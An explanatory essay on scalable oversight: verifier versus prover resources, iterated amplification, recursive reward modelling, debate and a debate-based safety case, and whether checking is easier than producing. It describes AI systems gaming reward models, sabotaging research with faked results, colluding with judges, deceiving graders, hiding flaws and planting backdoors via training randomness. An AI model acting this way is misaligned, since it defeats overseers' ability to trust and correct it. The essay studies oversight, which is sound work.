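# Whether verifiers can have fewer resources than the AI systems they oversee

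## What does it mean for a verifier to have fewer resources?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose outputs people cannot reliably or practically judge themselves. Researchers usually describe it as involving two parties. The prover is the AI system that produces an answer and tries to get it accepted, and the verifier is the person, model or program that decides whether to accept it. Many proposals assume that the verifier has fewer resources than the prover. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) includes this assumption in its definition of scalable oversight, in which a bounded overseer must evaluate and steer a more capable system with "substantially fewer resources". The *Scalable Oversight* entry on LessWrong, an online forum for alignment research, adds the aim of producing a training signal that a model cannot easily game.

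Training is the main reason for wanting a verifier that needs few resources, because it requires judgments on a great many outputs and human time is scarce. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts contracts. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so an expert must read a whole contract to label one training example. If each reading takes an hour and training needs 100,000 labels, one expert working full time would need about fifty years. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken.

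Some tasks already have a verifier that needs few resources. AlphaZero plays Go far better than people do, so no human player can tell it which move to make next. But a few lines of code can determine who won a finished game, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this was enough for AlphaZero to train by playing against itself. Contracts have no final score that a program could compute in the same way.

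### Which resource?

"Fewer resources" can mean fewer computing steps, less elapsed time, fewer questions to human judges, less information, a less capable model, or less money. In practice, a verifier can be limited in one of these ways but not in others, and a result about one limit may not apply to the rest. Cleo Nardo's *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* (2026) makes a similar objection to the phrase "hard to verify", comparing the division of tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens.

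Total computing steps and elapsed time can differ widely when many machines work at once. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-found proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. According to the company's account, quoted in a blog post of the same title by Willison (2026), the proof was found about 88 hours after the first agents were launched. Translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and checking it took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long as discovery. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives the number of agents as 10,000. If all of them ran throughout, discovery took 880,000 agent-hours, and unless the translation used a similar number of agents, the gap in computing steps was far wider than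 the gap in hours.

A human-judgment query is one question put to a person, or to whatever stands for a person's judgment in a model of oversight. A verifier can make few of these queries and still use a lot of computation. Guan and colleagues tested a protocol for checking long computations that repeatedly consult a black box standing for human judgment. Their largest computation consulted the box about 67 million times (2²⁶). Across all the sizes they tried, the verifier needed a median of about 76 consultations. Its savings in running time were much smaller. After a one-time set-up, the verifier took an eighth as long as running the largest computation directly. For computations with fewer than about seven million consultations, it saved human judgments but took longer than running them directly.

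A proof checker, by contrast, can work through a very long proof without human help, but it cannot tell whether the formal statement is the theorem that mathematicians had in mind. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch worries that the theorem may be coded into Lean incorrectly, so that the software certifies something other than what its users intended. Somebody still has to read the statement, and the rest of the check depends on this small amount of human judgment. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider read the Lean statement for one AI-written result and found it correct, though for a somewhat weaker bound than the paper's.

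A verifier may instead lack information, which extra computation may not make up for. The black box in the experiment by Guan and colleagues was an image classifier that names a handwritten digit when given six of its pixels. It came from an early experiment on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposing answers before a judge. The classifier was the judge, and a much faster computer would not help it because it never receives the rest of the image.

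The evidence is mixed on treating model capability as a stand-in for all of the above, as people often do. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one language model to flag errors in another's answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, a verifier of the same size from a different model family did as well as a substantially stronger one, and the capability gap barely correlated with success (0.12). On TriviaQA, where the model must come up with the answer itself, the correlation was 0.63. A stronger verifier helped there, which the paper attributes to it knowing things the first model did not. A verifier that only equals the first model in capability may therefore be good enough for some tasks but not others.

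Measuring resources in money makes them comparable but hides which one is short. A lawyer who reads a contract uses almost no machine computation but may cost far more than the model that wrote it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) prices a human check by the checker's wage and the time needed to give feedback, then lets a cheaper AI check replace it where one exists. Comparing costs alone can make this substitution look better than it is, because a checker that shares the prover's weaknesses will tend to miss the same errors.

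### Three colours and a hundred nodes

A small puzzle shows how large a gap in computing steps can be. A graph is a set of points (nodes), some of which are joined in pairs by lines (edges). The puzzle is to colour each node of a graph with 100 nodes and 300 edges red, green or blue so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. The nodes might be exams and the colours three time slots, with an edge joining any two exams that have a student in common.

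To check a proposed colouring, the verifier compares the colours at the two ends of each edge, which takes 300 comparisons. Finding a valid colouring by exhaustive search can take far more work. Each of the 100 nodes has three possible colours, so there are 3¹⁰⁰ colourings, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A machine that tried a billion of them every second could need more than 10³¹ years.

That figure is an upper limit, because a sensible program drops a partial colouring at the first clash. The best known algorithms for three colours need only about 1.33 times as many steps for each added node. For 100 nodes, that is about two trillion steps, which one computer can manage. But nobody has found a method that stays efficient on every graph as graphs get larger. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), lists three-colouring among tens of thousands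 of equivalent problems, which either all have a fast solution or all lack one. Whether they have one is the P versus NP problem, which remains open. The quick check also works only when the prover claims that a valid colouring exists. If the prover claims that none exists, there is no colouring to inspect, and nobody knows a comparably short check that works for every graph. Researchers disagree about how closely the puzzle resembles real tasks, where checking may not be easier than solving.

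The cost ratio is the amount of a resource used to verify an answer divided by the amount used to generate it, with both in the same unit. Checking an answer to the puzzle takes 300 comparisons, so the ratio is about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁶ if the prover uses exhaustive search. If the prover uses the better algorithm, the ratio is roughly 10⁻¹⁰, treating one comparison as one step. The ratio is higher in the second case because the prover does less work, while the check stays the same.

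So the ratio can rise while checking stays as hard as before. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes this happening to research papers. A better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers with little extra effort, but someone must still do the work of verifying each one. Even when the ratio is low, the total work of checking may be unmanageable, because it depends on how many outputs need a check. The ratio also depends on which resource is measured. At the largest size that Guan and colleagues tried, the verifier's ratio was one eighth in running time and about one in 880,000 in queries, based on the verifier's median of 76 queries.

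### How costs grow with the task

A ratio measured at one task size is a poor guide to the ratio at larger sizes, so theorists describe how the resources required grow with task size. The table shows how they change when the task size doubles from 100 to 200.

| Growth | Steps at size 100 | Steps at size 200 | A task that behaves this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 10 | Reading ten sentences of a contract, whatever its length |
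| Logarithmic | 7 | 8 | Finding a name in a sorted list by halving it again and again |
| Linear | 100 | 200 | Reading every page once |
| Polynomial (here the square) | 10,000 | 40,000 | Comparing every page with every page |
| Exponential (here powers of 2) | about 10³⁰ | about 10⁶⁰ | Trying every combination of yes and no answers |

Polynomial growth means that the computation needed rises no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and theorists commonly use it as a working definition of "feasible". In the colouring puzzle, the work of checking grows linearly with the number of edges, while the work of exhaustive search grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Adding ten nodes with three edges each adds 30 comparisons to the check but multiplies the number of possible colourings by 59,049.

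Growth rates describe what happens as tasks get very large, and they can mislead about tasks of ordinary size. A result from October 2026 is an extreme case. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some setting of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. For 25 years, many researchers assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially, a conjecture called the exponential time hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI and then Anthropic released AI-written proofs that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a model found the core algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input.

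The result also applies to the colouring puzzle, which becomes a 3-SAT problem with 300 variables when each node is given three yes-or-no variables, one for each colour. In principle, the prover's computation therefore need not grow exponentially. In practice, the result makes no difference. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that its algorithm remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input of that size.

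### Oracles, completeness and soundness

An audit illustrates the remaining terms. A bookkeeper presents a year's total, backed by 10,000 receipts. The auditor doesn't have time to check them all, so she picks some at random and calls the shops to ask whether those receipts are genuine. The bookkeeper is the prover and the auditor is the verifier.

The shops act as an oracle, something that answers questions but can't be inspected. The auditor hears yes or no and never sees the shops' books. In the theory of oversight, the oracle most often represents human judgment, which people can exercise but cannot write out as a program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use it to represent search results and sensor readings. They measure the human effort of training by counting only the verifier's queries, because only those go to a human rater. The provers can use what they have learned to predict how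 a person would answer.

Completeness means that an honest prover with a correct answer can convince the verifier. Soundness means that a dishonest prover with a wrong answer can do so only with small probability. An audit needs both, since an auditor who rejected every set of books would satisfy soundness but not completeness.

Sampling protects the auditor only when a false total requires many false receipts. If 500 of the 10,000 receipts are forged, 60 random calls will miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time. If the fraud consists of one large forged receipt, the same 60 calls will miss it more than 99 per cent of the time.

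A single run of a protocol can have a fairly high probability of error, because repetition reduces it. Under the main theorem of Guan and colleagues, an honest prover always succeeds and a cheating prover succeeds at most a third of the time. A verifier that repeats the protocol 20 times with fresh randomness, and rejects after any failure, does 20 times the work but cuts a cheating prover's chance of success to about three in ten billion.

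These definitions assume that the verifier performs its check correctly, which is reasonable for a program but doubtful for a tired person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore separates the rate at which a check would pass a false claim from the rate at which the person performs the check wrongly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* adds that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it. Giving the verifier more computing power would not obviously prevent human mistakes in performing the check or reduce the influence of framing.

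One question is whether a verifier with less of some named resource can be reliable, meaning both complete and sound. Computer scientists have studied this since long before modern AI, and they have precise answers when the resource is computing steps. The other question is whether such a verifier stays reliable as the prover grows. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points to work that measures how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between overseer and model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is pessimistic about the case where the scarce resource is human attention. It argues that the supply of AI labour can expand without limit while human oversight cannot, so the share of AI work that people can verify falls towards zero.

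## Which oversight proposals assume a weaker verifier, and which give the verifier more?

The prediction that AI work will overwhelm human oversight applies most directly when a person checks that work alone. Most proposals for scalable oversight give the person help, in varying amounts. Under some of them, the person and the helpers together use several times as much compute on a question as the model they are training, though the human contributes little of the work. The verifying system as a whole can therefore be stronger than the model even when the person is weaker.

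### A person without help

In the simplest arrangement, people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to earn high ratings. Rating every output would take too long. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that learning one Atari game by trial and error can take weeks of playing time. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings and score the remaining outputs.

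A reward model extends a limited number of human judgments to many outputs, but it does not help the raters judge anything they could not judge before. The prover can also exploit the reward model's mistakes. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new Atari agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model went up while its actual game score plummeted. Fresh ratings during training can correct such mistakes, but people have to keep supplying the ratings.

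The verifier's capability is a harder limit than the number of ratings. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* points out that people do not become able to reliably evaluate harder tasks as AI progresses, and predicts that training on human feedback will start to fail when models work beyond the level people can evaluate. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer and decides whether to accept it has a similar problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compares this to consultancy, an experimental set-up in which one model argues for an answer and replies to a weaker judge's questions. The judge can ask for more information, but all of it comes from the model whose answer is in doubt. Weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, gives the weaker model no help either.

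Human supervision, sometimes assisted by an ordinary chatbot, is still the main form of oversight in use, according to *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, a post by a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. This section therefore covers designs, some of which researchers have tested on a small scale.

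### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for tasks too large for one person to judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. It would take about ten years to see which design works better. But a person could ask the current model to estimate the costs, look for risks and work out which neighbourhoods each design would serve, and then combine the answers. The person and several copies of the model form an amplified overseer. The model learns to give the overseer's answer without the intermediate questions. The improved model then makes the overseer better, and the process repeats. This overseer supplies answers for the model to imitate, unlike verifiers that accept or reject answers.

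One task from the experiments shows how the loop starts. A fixed rule moves 64 items among 64 positions, and the model must work out where an item ends up after up to 63 such moves. At first, the model answers at random. The overseer can look up the effect of a single move, so it can work out two or three moves without help, and the model learns to copy those answers. To find the result of six moves, the overseer asks the model for the result of three, then asks for three more from there. For seven, it looks up one extra move. Once the model can handle up to seven moves, the same method works for up to 15, then 31, then 63.

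Four processes run in parallel during training:

1. The person answers sample questions with the current model's help, and the system records each sub-question and decision.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person.
3. The imitation of the person and the current model together answer many more questions.
4. The current model trains on those answers.

Answering one question this way took three to ten calls to the current model and as many to the imitation of the person. The trained model answers in one call, so the overseer uses more compute by design. Training compute increased by a smaller factor, because Christiano and colleagues trained on each answer about ten times. Total compute per question was roughly double that of ordinary training on known correct answers.

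But amplification requires far fewer human judgments than ordinary training. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples, which would be prohibitively expensive if an expert had to supply them. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task to the overseer, the role a person would fill. The person can also have less information, reading small parts of a hundred-page document while copies of the model handle the rest.

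These savings come from experiments on artificial puzzles in which a hand-written program played the person. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't test whether people can break down real tasks, and they expect real tasks to need far more queries. Their central assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. The improvement can be small, because the model can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10 per cent better than one.

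A greater worry is that errors build up, because each harder answer depends on several easier ones. In the experiments, the overseer was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was at the level below. Suppose that answers about two or three moves are right 99 per cent of the time, and that each answer at a later level needs two correct answers from the level before. If errors are independent and training neither adds nor removes any, accuracy falls to about 85 per cent at 32 to 63 moves. The overseer's extra compute does not prevent this unless some of it is used to catch errors.

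### Earlier models as assistants

Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, is a form of iterated amplification in which people score outputs with AI help. People first train an agent on tasks they can evaluate alone. That agent then helps them evaluate the next agent, which does more general work, and so on. The aim is to train agents on tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided, perhaps because the output is machine code or because its effects take years to appear, as when a new gene enters an ecosystem.

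One example in the proposal is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person would have to read each novel in full to rate it, so an assistant could help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar, describing how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these tasks, so they can train the assistant with ordinary ratings. The assistant may be much less capable than the novelist because its tasks are narrower. The proposal doesn't set a compute budget, so the people and their assistants could use more or less compute than the agent they are evaluating.

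With each round, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the detail to trusted agents. This saves human time but makes omissions more harmful. If nobody assesses some aspect of the novel, the new agent may change that aspect in any way that raises its score elsewhere. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to assess and another could look for gaps in it. They say it is an open question whether mistakes grow from one round to the next. If researchers could show that the mistakes stay within bounds, they could argue step by step that the whole chain of agents is trustworthy, as in a proof by induction.

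Assistants also need to be good at helping with evaluation, which is a different skill from doing the task. In *Oversight of automated research via summarisation*, a strong model worked out the grammar of an invented language from examples and wrote a short summary of it. A weaker model then used the summary to translate phrases or judge translations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 93 per cent accuracy as a translator, but this skill did not carry over to writing useful summaries. This was a toy test, but it supports the decision in recursive reward modelling to train each assistant specifically to help with evaluation.

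### Should the overseer be more capable than the system?

With recursive reward modelling, the newest agent may be more capable than any of the agents that help to judge it. Christiano had earlier argued that the overseer should be smarter than the system it oversees, but that this is not enough. Suppose that an AI system has to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with a few changes. The system needs to look at only one picture, but an overseer who wants to rule out copying would have to compare the result with every existing picture. Even a much smarter overseer may be unable to do this, so it also needs information about how the system produced its output.

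An overseer may find it hard to learn whether an AI system copied a painting. If the system looked up the painting while it worked, a log can show which one. If it memorised the painting during training, the copy is somewhere in its parameters, where nobody can simply read it. Developers could reward the system for explanations that help the overseer, but that reward would conflict with the reward for the picture, because a truthful explanation will sometimes lower the picture's score. An overseer that rejected everything it did not understand would also reject good actions whose reasons are hard to find.

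It is also unclear where a smarter overseer would come from once AI systems outperform people. Amplification is one possible source. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the amplified overseer also inspects the model whenever training changes it. Since this overseer is a person with access to the model, it should be at least as capable as the model alone if the person uses the model well. But the overseer can still have blind spots, and because training reinforces whatever scores highly, it can produce behaviour that exploits them even when the system was not looking for them.

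Transluce tries to separate skill at oversight from general capability. *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* argues that general-purpose assistants will become superhuman overseers only when AI systems are superhuman in general, which would be too late. A smaller model with specialised training might become a superhuman overseer sooner. The post's main evidence is a model that describes which inputs activate a given neuron. It was built from a Llama model with eight billion parameters and did better than GPT-4, which is probably at least ten times larger. Neuron descriptions are unusually easy to score, because researchers can test whether a description predicts the neuron's real activity.

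Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes doing this on a much larger scale. The overseer would train on the results of about 100,000 programs, each running an experiment on the overseen model with about 10,000 inputs. That gives a billion records, or about a trillion tokens, comparable to the training data of a model with tens of billions of parameters. People could then ask the overseer whether the model has an objective that it would not disclose, an example from *Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026). Such an overseer could be smaller than the model and still contain far more information about the model's behaviour than any person has. However, the experiments might have to be repeated for every new model.

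A commenter on the Transluce post objected that the model being overseen could learn to deceive even a superhuman grader. The risk is greatest if developers train the model on the grader's verdicts. If they used the grader only for occasional audits, the model would have fewer chances to learn the grader's weaknesses, but the grader would also be less useful.

### Debate, and a safety argument built on its judge

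In debate, the judge stays weak. A second AI system, about as capable as the first, looks for flaws in the first system's answer that the judge could not find alone, and presents them in a form the judge can assess. Christiano and colleagues contrast debate with amplification, in which independent copies of the model answer each sub-question. In debate, each sub-question goes to a system with a side to defend, so the judge has to work out the truth from the claims of two opposing debaters.

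In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, show how much can depend on that judge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In theirs, an AI agent does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. It might work for 12 hours on something that would take people one or two weeks, then send back a response resembling a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is sabotage, such as faked results, which Buhl and colleagues hope to prevent by using debate to train the agent to give correct answers. Their argument has four claims.

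The first claim, that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, is mostly about the debaters. It would fail if the agent avoided some winning strategies so that training could not reinforce them, and Buhl and colleagues do not know a robust way to rule this out. The judge matters indirectly, because learning to win is useful only if the judge rewards correct answers.

The second claim is that an agent that debates well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. The argument for this claim depends directly on the judge. Developers cannot compare the agent's answers with known correct ones, because if they had those, they would not need debate. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine an exhaustive debate in which the judge hears every possible argument and counter-argument. They need to show that this exhaustive debate would arrive at the truth, and that a real debate,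 which follows only one line of argument, usually gives the same result.

In practice, the judge would often be a model that simulates human judgment, because people could not judge enough debates. The developer must therefore show that people make no large systematic errors and that the model imitates them accurately. Random errors should cancel out during training, but biases that many people share would not. The simulated judge might also deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

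The third claim is that the error rate will stay low once the agent is in use. The developers would keep training the agent on debates about its current work, with the same kind of reward. If the judge has a blind spot, this training will not remove it.

The fourth claim is that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. This depends partly on how isolated the data centre is and how many bad actions sabotage would require. It also depends on the judge, because its blind spots can raise the error rate and so the number of bad actions. Suppose that the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and that sabotage needs 40 bad ones. An error rate of 1 per cent gives about ten bad actions. If the judge's blind spots allow an error rate of 5 per cent, the expected number is 50, which is enough for sabotage. UK AISI's research agenda adds that standard learning theory treats errors as random,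 whereas an advanced system might choose where to make them.

Buhl and colleagues say their argument "is not strong with current techniques", and they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure. UK AISI is exploring a debate design that assumes people are wrong about some unknown small fraction of questions and reports uncertainty when those errors could change the answer. Replacing debate with another method might not avoid the problem. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) hopes that the same sub-problems would matter if researchers put a different oversight method into the same argument. Amplification, for example, also depends on human judgment, because the person's choices about how to combine answers define what counts as a good answer.

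The table lists the resources in which each proposal leaves the verifier poorer, and what makes up the difference.

| Proposal | Who verifies | Where the verifier is poorer | What makes up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct human feedback | A person, with a reward model that extends the ratings | Human judgments; capability on hard tasks | The reward model saves judgments; nothing adds capability |
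| Iterated amplification | A person, or an imitation of one, with several calls to the current model | Human judgments; information the person reads (but richer in compute) | Copies of the current model |
| Recursive reward modelling | A person with earlier agents as assistants | Human judgments; capability | Narrower tasks for each assistant |
| More capable overseer | An overseer smarter than the system | Information about how the system reached its output | Logs, inspection and explanations |
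| Specialised oversight assistant | A person with a model trained on experiments | Model size and general capability | Data about the system under oversight |
| Debate | A person, or a model that simulates one | Human judgments; capability | An opponent's search for flaws |

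## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Proposals that give the verifier fewer resources than the prover rely on the common intuition that recognising a good answer takes fewer resources than producing one. For puzzles such as graph colouring, those resources are computing steps. They are mostly a person's working time and skill when the task is a contract, research paper or plan, and researchers disagree about how far the intuition holds for such tasks.

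A small programming task helps test their arguments. A bank asks an AI system for a program that moves money between customers' accounts. If the payer's balance is at least as large as the amount to be paid, the program subtracts that amount from the payer's account and adds it to the payee's. It handles ordinary payments correctly but does not reject negative amounts. A customer who "pays" someone −£100 passes the balance check and takes £100 out of that person's account.

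### The case for cheap checking

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. For example, people can tell who is winning at a sport they play badly, and can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Recursive reward modelling depends on this, because if evaluation is easier, a person with AI assistants has an advantage over a generator about as capable as those assistants.

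Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet separate committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject. This is limited evidence that reviewers judge papers accurately, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, mostly on rejections. Committees can also agree because they overlook the same flaw.

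Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the proposal for iterated amplification, makes a similar case from experience in research and development. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Testing whether a graphics chip works well is much easier than designing and building it. His software example assumes that the checker can use the program, get a clear explanation of it and have the producer write good tests. At the bank, a clerk who cannot program could move £10 between two test accounts and look at the balances. This would confirm within a minute that ordinary payments work, but would not reveal the problem with negative amounts.

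Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), is more selective. Some tasks, such as Sudoku, are far easier to check than to solve. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. A claim that people should eat only bison and broccoli takes seconds to make and years to test. Wei argues that AI systems will learn a task more easily the better it meets five conditions:

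- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking one solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the result of the check closely tracks real quality
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or a set of tests for a program. The bank could write 200 tests once and run them on every later version in seconds. Wei specifies that such tests need ample coverage. If none of the bank's 200 tests uses a negative amount, for example, the flawed program passes them all, and a developer who trained a model on those tests would reward flawed and sound programs equally.

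### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from a biased sample of problems. People often illustrate it with the conjecture that P ≠ NP, but NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture therefore supports only the weaker claim that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check.

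Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. This is easy, since a program that prints a word and ends will do. But no general method can determine whether any given program halts. Checking is harder because the writer can choose an easy program, while the checker must handle any program submitted.

Christiano replies that the checker does not have to accept whatever it is given. Suppose a buyer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one 6.0000001 inches tall. Measuring it precisely enough to be sure would be harder than making a 12-inch pile, but the buyer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, the bank could demand a short program with an explanation for each line and reject anything its staff cannot follow.

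Under this policy, the verifier sometimes rejects correct work, so it protects soundness but sacrifices some completeness. Leike accepts that tradeoff. In his example, a model writes code that relies on its "intuition" that some large number is prime, but it can't show why. The overseers would have to reject the code even if the intuition were right, and perhaps run something much slower instead. That may be acceptable for a bank, but it is less acceptable if the valuable outputs are mostly ones that people cannot follow.

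One participant in the discussion pointed out that, for a given yes-or-no problem, checking never has to be harder than solving, because the verifier can ignore the prover's answer and solve the problem independently. This doesn't help a verifier that has too few resources to do the prover's work.

Leike also gives counterexamples to the principle that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he says the real question is whether the principle fails for something people care about, and he claims it holds for academic research, including alignment research.

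### Knowing what to ask

Wentworth also objects that in much everyday work, most of the difficulty lies in knowing which questions to ask, and that takes expertise the checker lacks. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says he would mostly share Christiano's views on AI if he thought checking was generally easy. He gives the example of a refrigerator buyer, who can check the price and size in the shop but may overlook poor ergonomics. Leike concedes that nutritional supplements are a similar case. They often lack their advertised benefits or ingredients, because buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out.

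Software has the same problem. Wentworth imagines paying a contractor for part of an app and receiving a large block of code. Formal verification tools can in principle prove that code meets a specification, but writing down everything the customer wants can take as much work as writing the code.

The bank's program shows how a specification can miss a flaw. Staff at the bank might reasonably require that no payment changes the total amount of money in all accounts. A mathematical proof could establish that the program meets this requirement for every possible input. The flawed program would pass, since the £100 that leaves one account arrives in the other. To rule out the flaw, the staff would also have had to think to require that nobody can take money from an account without its owner's consent.

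### When the producer wants to deceive

Checking is harder when a flaw is deliberate rather than an honest mistake, because the producer can look for whatever the checker is likely to miss. Wentworth argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem. If reviewers faced a death sentence for missing one, hardly anyone would consider themselves competent to review. He similarly argues that fraud is easier to catch than to commit only if investigators are allowed to miss most of it.

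Christiano agrees that most fraud may go uncaught but thinks that a meaningful chance of catching it is enough to delegate work to AI. That depends on how much damage one successful act of sabotage can do. If each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of being discovered, a system that makes ten attempts has a 99.9 per cent chance of being caught at least once. But if a single success would cause an irreversible disaster, the first attempt has a 50 per cent chance of causing it.

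Christiano's more important reply distinguishes confirming that a program has no security flaws from confirming a flaw that somebody points out. The first is hard, because an attacker can hide a flaw in a single place while the defender has to search everywhere. The second is usually easy. If the amount in the bank's program is a 64-bit number, trying every amount for one pair of accounts would take about 585 years at a billion tries a second. A clerk who is told that negative amounts are the problem can enter −£100 and see the result at once. If another AI system does the searching, the person may only have to check what it finds.

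Wentworth doubts that this generalises. People would rarely notice when they had failed to recognise a real flaw, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such failures are rare. He points to juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though lawyers on each side try to expose the other's errors. Another participant suggested that jurors may instead misunderstand or ignore the criteria they are supposed to apply.

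Christiano answers that people can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise. Software is a good place to look, since someone who cannot explain a vulnerability can still prove it exists by attacking the system. He examined some entries to a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. People devised these attacks, so they are only modest evidence about what a more capable system could devise.

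Another objection is that finding and fixing flaws one at a time never establishes that none remain. After the bank fixes the flaw with negative amounts, it still does not know whether the program mishandles two payments that arrive at the same time. An assistant that reports no further problems might have found them all or might be hiding some, and people have to take its word for it, even though they can easily check the problems it does report.

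### Plans from a more capable system

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, goes further and argues that people could not check a sufficiently consequential plan from a system more capable than they are, because they could not foresee all its results. He is equally doubtful that people can tell good alignment research from bad. Christiano thinks the claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because people in research and development often successfully assess work they could not have done.

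Leike's own post gives an example of what worries Yudkowsky. An AI system writes code for training its successor. By controlling only the random numbers used in training, it could plant a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour in the new model. A reviewer who does not know this is possible would have no reason to check where the random numbers come from, and more time to read the code would help little. Running the code to test it may be too dangerous, and Leike acknowledges that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

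Leike also replies that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people could not make progress on it either, because a researcher who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it worked. This is a good argument about sincere work, but it applies less well to work from a system that is trying to mislead its reviewers, which few human researchers do. The answer may also vary within the field, since *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* observes that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. For instance, reviewers can check an experiment by rerunning it, which they cannot do with an argument about how future systems will behave.

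Bad proposals can fool reviewers even when the system isn't trying to deceive them. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier statement of Leike's plan, objects that selecting proposals that look promising to reviewers also selects proposals that fool them. Suppose a system produces 10,000 proposals, 50 of them good, and a reviewer accepts every good one and 2 per cent of the bad ones. The reviewer accepts 199 bad proposals along with the 50 good ones, so about 80 per cent of the accepted proposals are bad, even though the reviewer judged about 98 per cent of all the proposals correctly.

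The same arithmetic shows why a reviewer need not be perfect to be useful. If the reviewer accepted only 0.2 per cent of the bad proposals, about 20 would get through, and most of the accepted work would be good. The reviewer's usefulness depends on whether the system can produce good work more easily than bad work that passes. Christiano expects that it can for many kinds of work, because someone who tries hard to make hardware that people will find useful typically makes useful hardware. However, training against a fixed reviewer can make bad work that passes easier to produce, by teaching the system which bad proposals the reviewer accepts.

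### AI-written proofs and the Lean checker

Reviewers have also missed flaws in mathematical proofs. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the error. Such errors are much less likely to go unnoticed in proofs written for Lean, a proof-checking language. By late 2026, AI systems were writing Lean proofs for major open problems.

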